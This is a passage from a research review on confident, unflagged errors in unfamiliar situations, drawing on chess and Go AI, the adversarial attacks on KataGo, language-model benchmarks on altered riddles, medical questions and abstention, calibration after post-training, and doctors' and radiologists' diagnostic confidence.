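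None of these results shows whether the failures were silent. Mészáros and colleagues report the total probability that the model gave to all legal moves, but not the probability it gave to the move it chose, or whether that probability was lower when the move was bad. They have released the model, so other researchers could check.

### Whole games, and the order in which the model learned the rules

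Small errors add up over a full game. The researchers entered the model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games against each. It scored 61% of the available points in standard chess and came third of six, but scored 36% in Chess960 and came fifth. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last with 15%. Still, 96% of its moves in Horde were legal, and it won 76 of its 500 games, including 45 as Black, which has to capture every pawn instead of giving checkmate.

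On the website Lichess, the model's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in fast standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling the pieces also hurts human opponents, who rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish calculates afresh in every position. That is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, because each is based on 100 games and people were the opponents in only 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games. An earlier, much smaller model built by the same method had a large gap against other programs, with ratings of 2054 in standard blitz and 1539 in Chess960 (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*).

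The 270-million-weight model learned the rules in a consistent order. It learned first to move only its own pieces, then to choose a legal move in familiar puzzles, and then to do so in the removed ones. After that it began to recognise all the legal moves, again in familiar puzzles first. Most of this happened in the first million of ten million training steps, and legality then kept improving slowly on both kinds of puzzle. Because the model went through its training material almost five times, this is evidence against the idea that repetition makes a network worse at applying rules to unfamiliar boards. The researchers measured the quality of the moves only at the end, so we don't know how it changed during training.

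### Narrow and broad training

The variety of the training positions seems to matter more than how often each one is repeated. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small language models only on chess positions and best moves. One learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions and made legal moves in 98.5% of new puzzle positions. Another learned from about 55,000 positions taken from engine games, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. Judging by the amount of text in each training run, the second model was trained on each position about twelve times as often as the first. The two sets of positions also differed in kind and number, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

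General-purpose language models have had more trouble with the rules of chess than networks trained only on chess have. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked several language models for the best move in three kinds of position. The familiar positions had occurred in at least 1,000 games between strong players, the near ones were reached by ten random moves from each side, and the far ones had pieces placed at random.

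| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Illegal, familiar | Illegal, near | Illegal, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Many of Claude's failures on the scattered boards were answers that ran past the length limit, but its failure rate was still 54% without them. When GPT-5 reasoned at moderate length, its average loss per move fell by 72%, counting an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. It still lost three pawns per move on scattered boards, compared with about a tenth of a pawn on familiar ones. All these models date from February 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

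The specialised transformer followed the rules on strange boards much more reliably than these generalists did. The two studies used different boards, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is some evidence against the view that specialisation itself makes a system brittle.

### How people compare

Sala and Gobet confirmed that human masters keep a small advantage over weaker players in recalling random positions, but this is little evidence of how well they would play from one. Players in a recall test reconstruct the board from memory, while the transformer receives the whole position when it chooses a move. Recall also has one right answer for each square, and an unsure player can leave a square empty. A position may have several equally good moves, and the transformer must always output one. A master's recall of a random board therefore can't be compared directly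 with a network's rate of agreement with Stockfish.

Chess players' performance outside their own openings is a better comparison. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes a study in which Bilalić and colleagues tested players on positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they didn't play. In the unfamiliar openings, players' recall and problem solving were worse by about one standard deviation of skill, or 200 rating points. A grandmaster would perform like a master, still far above most players. According to *No level up!*, studies in several other fields suggest that experts fall back on general methods when their specific knowledge doesn't apply.

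The small transformer's rating was about 500 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess, which suggests that networks lose more strength in unfamiliar positions than people do. The comparison is rough, since the two games have separate ratings, and an opening that a grandmaster doesn't play is still much more familiar to them than a shuffled back row.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that people, unlike language models, can find legal moves in any position. That is surely true of strong players with enough time, but the researchers tested no people and suggest doing so in future work. A useful test would give masters the same scattered boards, ask for a move and a confidence rating, and score their moves the way the networks' moves were scored.

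### How a weak opponent beats a superhuman Go program

The evidence of silent failures is much clearer in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network outputs candidate moves and an estimate of each side's chance of winning. A search then follows the promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Researchers measure search in "visits" per move.

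Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It learned to build a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it with a ring, then surround the ring and capture it. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

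| KataGo's search per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search evidently helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. The search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring, so it may stop exploring the dangerous moves before it reaches the capture.

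KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after the position has become hopeless. These are silent failures by any reasonable threshold. They are more extreme than those of the chess players who settled for smothered mate, because those players had found a winning move.

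Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. In one of those wins, the bot started with nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine and other players also beat several other leading Go programs this way, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

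David Wu, who created KataGo, offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players judge whether a group can survive partly by its "eyes", the empty points it encloses. For ordinary groups, they can tell real eyes from false ones by checking the corner points around them, but this rule of thumb can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network applies to them what it learned from ordinary groups. This is the most dangerous kind of near input, because most of the board looks normal but one feature changes the answer.

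The opponents searched for these positions, so their win rates show that blind spots exist but not how common they are. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Estimating a silent failure rate would require a sample of unfamiliar positions chosen without regard to whether KataGo fails on them.

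The attack doesn't show that training made the blind spot worse, either. It worked well against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. The researchers had tuned the attack to the later versions, so this difference isn't good evidence that the weakness developed during training. An attack developed against the early version did poorly against the later ones, so each stage of training may have had its own blind spots.

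### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started with the attack already under way. This soon made the program almost immune to the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. For the second, they alternately trained KataGo and its attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the local filters of convolutional networks caused the weakness. They trained a new or updated attacker against each defence. The table gives results at 65,536 visits. The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary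 of the research published by the non-profit FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo with added ring positions, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo with more added positions, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The attackers also differed between December and May, so the rise doesn't mean that the extra positions did harm. All four attackers used some form of ring. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 program. The program could be led to give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented the program from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well with more search.

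After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in most games, and finding the attacks had taken 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. But the defence didn't carry over reliably to new variations that look almost the same to a person. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the training had made the weakness harder to exploit when KataGo also searched more.

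Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a promising result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They mixed convolutional layers with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the mixed network lost 24% of games to the original attacker, while a purely convolutional one lost 70%. The result should be treated with caution because they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the other defences failed that test.

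Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against itself trains on the positions it tends to create, so millions more games may add little variety. This would explain how KataGo could become superhuman without learning to evaluate rings. The idea is plausible but unproven, since nobody has trained an equally strong program without self-play and attacked it in the same way.

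In the undated interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because of the added examples. But Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because stones can combine in too many ways for examples to cover them all. Looped groups can fool people at first too, but Wu thinks a person can often grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network needs a great many and still fails on some unusual combinations.

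## Language models on altered and unanswerable questions

Mészáros and colleagues knew exactly which kinds of chess position were missing from their model's training data. Developers of general-purpose language models usually can't tell whether a question is new to the model, because these models are trained on a large share of all public text. A model may have learned the answer to an unusual-looking question from an old web forum.

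Researchers can get around this problem by changing a famous puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong. The model has almost certainly seen the original but probably not the new version, so the new version is a near unfamiliar input. Researchers can also write questions from scratch, or ask about events after a model's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training text ends. *DeclineCraft* (2026) builds questions from web pages published after the cut-off, then checks whether models can answer them without seeing those pages. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 15.5%, so even recent events aren't wholly unfamiliar, perhaps because a model can infer or guess some of the answers.

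All these tests can go stale. Once the questions are online, the next generation of models may train on them.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle. The researchers gave nine models both versions of every riddle, ten times each. They also gave 100 people three original and three altered riddles each.

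| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models proposed a trick when a literal answer was enough. The researchers tested whether memorization was the cause by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

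This looks like a small example of the blind-spot claim, since knowing one problem well is associated with failing a similar one. But memorising a riddle doesn't always lead to this failure. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered ones.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Few participants knew the riddles, and the researchers excluded the answers of those who did. Like the people in Luchins's experiment who skipped the practice problems, the remaining participants had no habit to overcome. A better comparison would use people who know the riddles by heart. The models also answered without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before replying. Because the instructions asked for one definitive answer, the results don't show whether the models would otherwise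 have expressed doubt.

Models also fall back on familiar answers in other puzzle tests. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models, the newest from May 2025, were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions. *BrainBench* (2026) includes puzzles with an unstated physical constraint, on which models averaged 40%. For example, walking is usually the sensible way to get somewhere nearby, but not to a car wash, because you need to bring the car.

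*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) distinguishes two ways that language models fail on altered probability problems. When researchers disguised classic problems without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, which shows that models have trouble recognising a familiar problem in new words. The researchers also reversed the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should normally switch doors, so that the contestant should stay. Several models still answered "switch", so in this test, unlike the first, a familiar solution displaced the right one.

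### Medical questions with a misleading stock answer

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each was meant to trigger a routine response that the details of the case made wrong. One of them works like this:

1. A patient who takes a blood thinner is less alert than normal. Medical texts often link blood thinners with bleeding in the brain, so a CT scan of the head is the obvious next step.
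2. The question also mentions that the patient has no brain, because of a birth defect.
3. A person without a brain can't have a bleed in it, so the scan would be pointless.
4. The low alertness may be long-standing, so the right choice is to gather more information.

GPT-4o got this wrong. Its answer treated the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording as a possible sign of a bleed, although a patient without a brain couldn't have a normal recording. Kim and colleagues concede that doctors are unlikely to see such cases. They wanted to test whether a model can override a habit, and they used questions that required only basic medical knowledge so that gaps in knowledge wouldn't explain the errors.

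Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. To estimate confidence, the researchers put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and measured how often the answers agreed. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident, and smaller models more so. Larger models in the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families generally scored higher, but the largest Llama 3.1 model did worse than a smaller one.

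Newer models have caught up with the physicians. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning weren't significantly different from the physicians either, and newer reasoning models tended to be better calibrated. The human average is uncertain because only five physicians took part (95% confidence interval 55% to 75%). Some of the newer models may also have learned the answers, if the public questions were online early enough.

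Shidara and colleagues also found that, on the 20 questions most of the physicians missed, Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%. In the earlier study, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% and consistently wrong on 40%. This is progress, but it doesn't show that models avoid the trap better than physicians do, because choosing questions that physicians failed guarantees that physicians will score poorly.

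*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, and its results are less encouraging. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The descriptions in each pair are almost the same, but the second replaces the key evidence so that a different diagnosis is correct. The table shows what models did with the altered case after diagnosing the original correctly. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

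| Model | Originals diagnosed correctly | Altered case: correct | Altered case: kept the old diagnosis | Altered case: another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 28% | 43% | 29% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models have stronger habits and are therefore easier to trap. The table supports this only weakly. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two were equally good at finding the new one, and Claude's remaining errors were more varied. Size also had no consistent effect. Qwen3 models with 14, 32 and 235 billion weights kept the old diagnosis in 54%, 43% and 43% of cases.

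A model that overlooks the changed evidence will repeat its first diagnosis even if that diagnosis isn't especially familiar, so the measure can't distinguish missing the change from defaulting to a stock answer. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% of them sound, but no physicians took the test, so we don't know how many would have noticed the changes.

Training models to reason seems to reduce the problem without removing it. When Bedi and colleagues changed the answer options in medical questions, accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, but by 16.2 for o3-mini and 8.8 for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, according to The Decoder. Extra reasoning can also cause other errors. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that ignored an unusual condition in a simple card problem and solved the more complicated standard version instead.

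### Questions with no answer

Sometimes the right response is to abstain, by saying "I don't know", asking for a missing fact or pointing out a false assumption. Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. If the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some of these lacked essential details or rested on a false premise, while others concerned personal opinions, things nobody knows or facts that had changed since training. The main score was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set about things nobody knows to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. Increasing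 the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion weights made almost no difference to the score.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the main focus of their reasoning training. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but it abstained no more often, and on one set of mathematics problems it abstained less.

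The models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. CHREST and image classifiers also contain signs of unfamiliarity that don't reach the output.

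The finding is good evidence about those reasoning models, but it doesn't prove that all reasoning training has this effect. Two pairs of models are a small sample, and the results were mixed when the researchers varied o1's reasoning effort. Another language model judged whether each answer counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched people's 88% of the time.

### What newer models do

Many models from 2026 abstain readily, sometimes too readily. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models that use software tools to answer questions about satellite images. Twelve of its questions can't be answered from the available evidence, and each model tried each of them three times, for 36 runs per model. The last column covers answerable questions that require recognising something in the images.

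| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 runs | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score partly because it declined so many questions. It usually gave up on recognition questions after two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions on every attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Opus 5.5 shows that a model can abstain when it should and still answer most of the rest, although there were only twelve unanswerable questions.

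*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) found that models were much worse at judging when to abstain in a multiple-choice test of Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model that could identify the right answer should have switched from answering to abstaining, but abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. The largest increases were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1. The results of the two tests may differ because a model examining an image can look for evidence and find none, whereas in the Arctic test it has to be able to identify the right answer to detect that it's missing.

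When models do answer, their wording is a poor guide to whether they are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge (a word or phrase expressing uncertainty). Using hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Models gave 471 answers to questions that left out who or what they were about. Of these answers, 52% were wrong, and 73% of the wrong ones had no hedge, so about 38% of the answers were silent failures.

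### Confidence before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

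Kirichenko and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 models through these stages. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the models abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but not on those with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made abstention worse. More training can evidently improve or worsen abstention, depending on what it rewards.

Training after pretraining tends to worsen calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on four sets of questions. Base models of every size were well calibrated unless they reasoned step by step, which made them underconfident in mathematics. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated.

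The explanation lies in what each stage rewards. Suppose a certain word comes next in 70% of similar passages. If the model gives it probability *p*, its average loss in pretraining is:

average loss = −0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

The loss is 0.61 when *p* is 70% and 0.93 when *p* is 95%, so exaggerating confidence increases the loss. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss. Preference training instead raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with no penalty for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

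Long training makes image classifiers overconfident, even though their loss is similar to the one used in pretraining. Base models may differ because their training repeats data less. A classifier trains on the same images hundreds of times, whereas a base model usually goes through most of its text far fewer times and so has less opportunity to become certain of what it has memorised.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether a base model's confidence could be used to correct the finished model. Across five Qwen3 reasoning models, the base models' confidence was a poor guide to whether the answers were right. How often a reasoning model agreed with itself was a better guide.

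Most of this evidence comes from ordinary question sets, so it shows that post-training can make models overconfident in general, but not that the effect is larger on unfamiliar questions.

### How scoring can teach models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that can't distinguish false statements from true ones in pretraining will inevitably produce some false ones. They argue that this continues after post-training because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

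Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both can answer 60 questions correctly and can only guess at the other 40. The first model leaves those 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of them right and scores 70. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 40 and the first would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, since those tests would still reward guessing if developers only added new tests for made-up answers.

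*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely used tests that give no credit for uncertainty. It adds that people who compare answers for preference training often prefer confident ones. The effect of reinforcement learning on the Tülu 3 models also fits this argument, because rewarding only correct answers makes guessing worthwhile.

Test scores affect models only indirectly, by influencing which methods developers use and which models they release. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 often decline to answer, which shows that developers can produce such models even while many tests penalise abstention.

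Changing the reward can help too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model state its confidence with each answer and rewards both accuracy and calibration:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence gives an average reward of 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.36. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but this version improved it while largely preserving accuracy, including on kinds of question not covered in training. This is strong evidence against the idea that more training must make silent failures worse.

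Abstention is also fairly easy to change. Kirichenko and colleagues increased it with written instructions on when not to answer, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one training example can change when a reasoning model abstains. But the Arctic test shows why more abstention isn't enough: a model can become more cautious about all questions without getting better at recognising which ones it can't answer.

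### When pretraining goes on too long

More pretraining generally produces a better base model, but it can make the model harder to fine-tune. Springer and colleagues (2025) call this "catastrophic overtraining" in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They found it in several pretrained models of different sizes and designs, both when they fine-tuned the models and when they disturbed the weights in simple ways. Changes to the weights did more damage in heavily pretrained models.

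Springer and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests that the harm is worst when the new task is a poor match for the pretraining. In that case, the harm may be unavoidable even if engineers restrict how far fine-tuning can move the weights. They haven't established which features of pretraining determine how severe the harm is.

This supports part of the third prediction, because models trained for longer performed worse after adaptation. The effect resembles the loss of plasticity in networks that learn one task after another. But the experiments didn't test whether models detected their own errors, so they don't show whether very long pretraining makes silent failures more common.

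## Doctors and diagnostic models facing unfamiliar cases

In medicine, researchers can test doctors and models on cases where a biopsy or a later scan has settled the diagnosis. They can then count the errors and check whether the doctor or the model showed any doubt. Hospitals also use some models on real patients, so researchers can see how those models perform when the patients differ from those in the training data.

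### Confidence on easier and harder cases

In an online experiment, 118 American general internists (doctors who treat a wide range of adult illnesses) diagnosed four written cases. They received the information in stages and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4, so it barely reflected the steep drop in accuracy.

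The doctors asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, which suggests they did notice something. But more confident doctors asked for fewer extra tests, so misplaced confidence could stop them from finding a mistake. The averages don't show how many wrong answers would pass a fixed confidence threshold, and a hard case isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. The experiment shows that doctors' confidence can be a poor warning of mistakes, but it doesn't show that training caused this, because it didn't include a less trained group for comparison.

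*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) found a similar gap between sensing difficulty and acting on it. Residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and put more effort into them. But they wanted to consult another source in 68% of those cases and 59% of the cases they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Some language models have the same gap between detecting difficulty and acting on it.

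Doctors' confidence also seems to rise with the amount of information they have, even when it helps little. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes a classic study by Oskamp in which clinicians learned about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

### Confidence and years of practice

If the blind-spot claim is right, experienced doctors should be more prone to confident errors than beginners. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical students, residents and qualified dermatologists, fewer than 70 people in all. Each person looked at 50 photographs of skin conditions, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence.

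Students' average confidence was 14.8 percentage points higher than their accuracy, compared with 5.5 points for residents and 6.3 for dermatologists. Students' confidence was also almost unrelated to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.23 for residents and 0.35 for dermatologists. A correlation of 1 would mean that right answers always got higher confidence than wrong ones. Training therefore seems to have made confidence more informative, although the dermatologists were still overconfident.

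Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In 12.1% of these cases, people chose another diagnosis and recommended doing nothing. That is a silent failure with serious consequences, though in a clinic these people would also have had the patient's history and could have examined the skin under magnification.

Results across medicine are more mixed. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared confidence with accuracy. Clinicians' confidence generally matched their accuracy poorly, whatever their experience, with overconfidence in some studies and underconfidence in others. Experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence. But a misleading patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis while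 their confidence stayed fairly high.

Experience raises confidence more reliably than it raises accuracy. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (2024) found that more experienced optometrists were more confident. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, the most experienced group was both the most confident and the most accurate, so its confidence was at least partly justified. But in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a study of facial melanoma, greater confidence did not seem to come with greater accuracy. Doctors with less than a year's experience most often rated a case difficult and said they weren't confident, while all the more experienced groups most often rated it easy and said they were confident.

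Some studies found lower accuracy among doctors with more years of experience. In *Survey of practitioners’ competency for diagnosis of acute diseases* (2017), general practitioners' scores at reading chest X-rays were lower the longer ago they had graduated (a correlation of −0.44). Among doctors judging patients with vague complaints, the correlation between experience and accuracy was −0.25. But *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* (2022) found no relationship between rheumatologists' years of work and their accuracy.

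These declines are weak evidence that training itself does harm. Years since graduation also reflect a doctor's age, what medical schools taught when the doctor trained and how much the doctor has forgotten. A general practitioner who rarely reads X-rays may get worse at it from too little practice. As with the chess players, comparing different doctors can't show how a doctor's calibration changes over a career.

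Aiyer and colleagues describe one way that overconfidence could grow with experience. Doctors often don't learn how a case turned out, and may act as if hearing nothing meant they were right. Over the years, they could come to count undiscovered errors as successes. In the studies Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, feedback during training improved calibration, which suggests that calibration depends more on how often doctors find out they were wrong than on how many cases they see.

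### What radiologists miss

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe gave 24 radiologists a familiar task, searching CT scans for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer). The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, yet 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it. More than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

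Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. The result doesn't show that expertise caused the radiologists to miss the gorilla, an unfamiliar input, because all 25 people without medical training missed it too. Only four of the 49 people noticed it, all of them radiologists. If expertise made no difference, all four would be radiologists about 5% of the time by chance, so the radiologists' small advantage is also uncertain.

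*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested radiologists with a clinically important abnormality instead of a gorilla. Fifty radiologists, about half of them still in training, were asked to mark lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also contained a 9.1-centimetre breast tumour and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, 33 of the 50 (66%) said they had seen no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said they had seen no sign of swollen nodes.

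The radiologists who missed the tumour had about as many years of experience as those who found it. The data were about three times as likely if experience made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence against both a protective effect and a harmful one. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others.

In a second experiment, 30 other radiologists viewed the same scan with a list of possible abnormalities to check. Only one missed the tumour, and three missed the swollen nodes. Radiologists could evidently recognise this tumour, so a lack of suitable patterns in memory can't explain the misses in the first experiment. The narrow task in that experiment is a better explanation. However, the list named breast masses, which made the second test easier than an open-ended search.

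### Do experts miss more than novices?

*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons of experts and novices, covering 1,153 people. Among experts, 56% missed the unexpected object, compared with 62% of novices. Experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so experts could on average be either more or less likely to notice it. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference.

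Individual studies differ widely. The table combines results from Ekelund and colleagues and Hults and colleagues with those from a later fingerprint experiment, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023).

| Experts and comparison group | Unexpected object | Experts who missed it | Others who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists and untrained people | Gorilla in a lung scan | 83% | 100% |
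| Police officers and trainees | Gun on a car's dashboard | 33% | 58% |
| Advanced and basic resuscitation providers | Disconnected oxygen supply | 70% | 80% |
| Anaesthetists and medical students | Patient's head moving during surgery | 58% | 17% |
| Fingerprint analysts and novices | Small gorilla at the edge of a print | 70% | 80% |
| Fingerprint analysts and novices | Large gorilla across a print | 90% | 55% |

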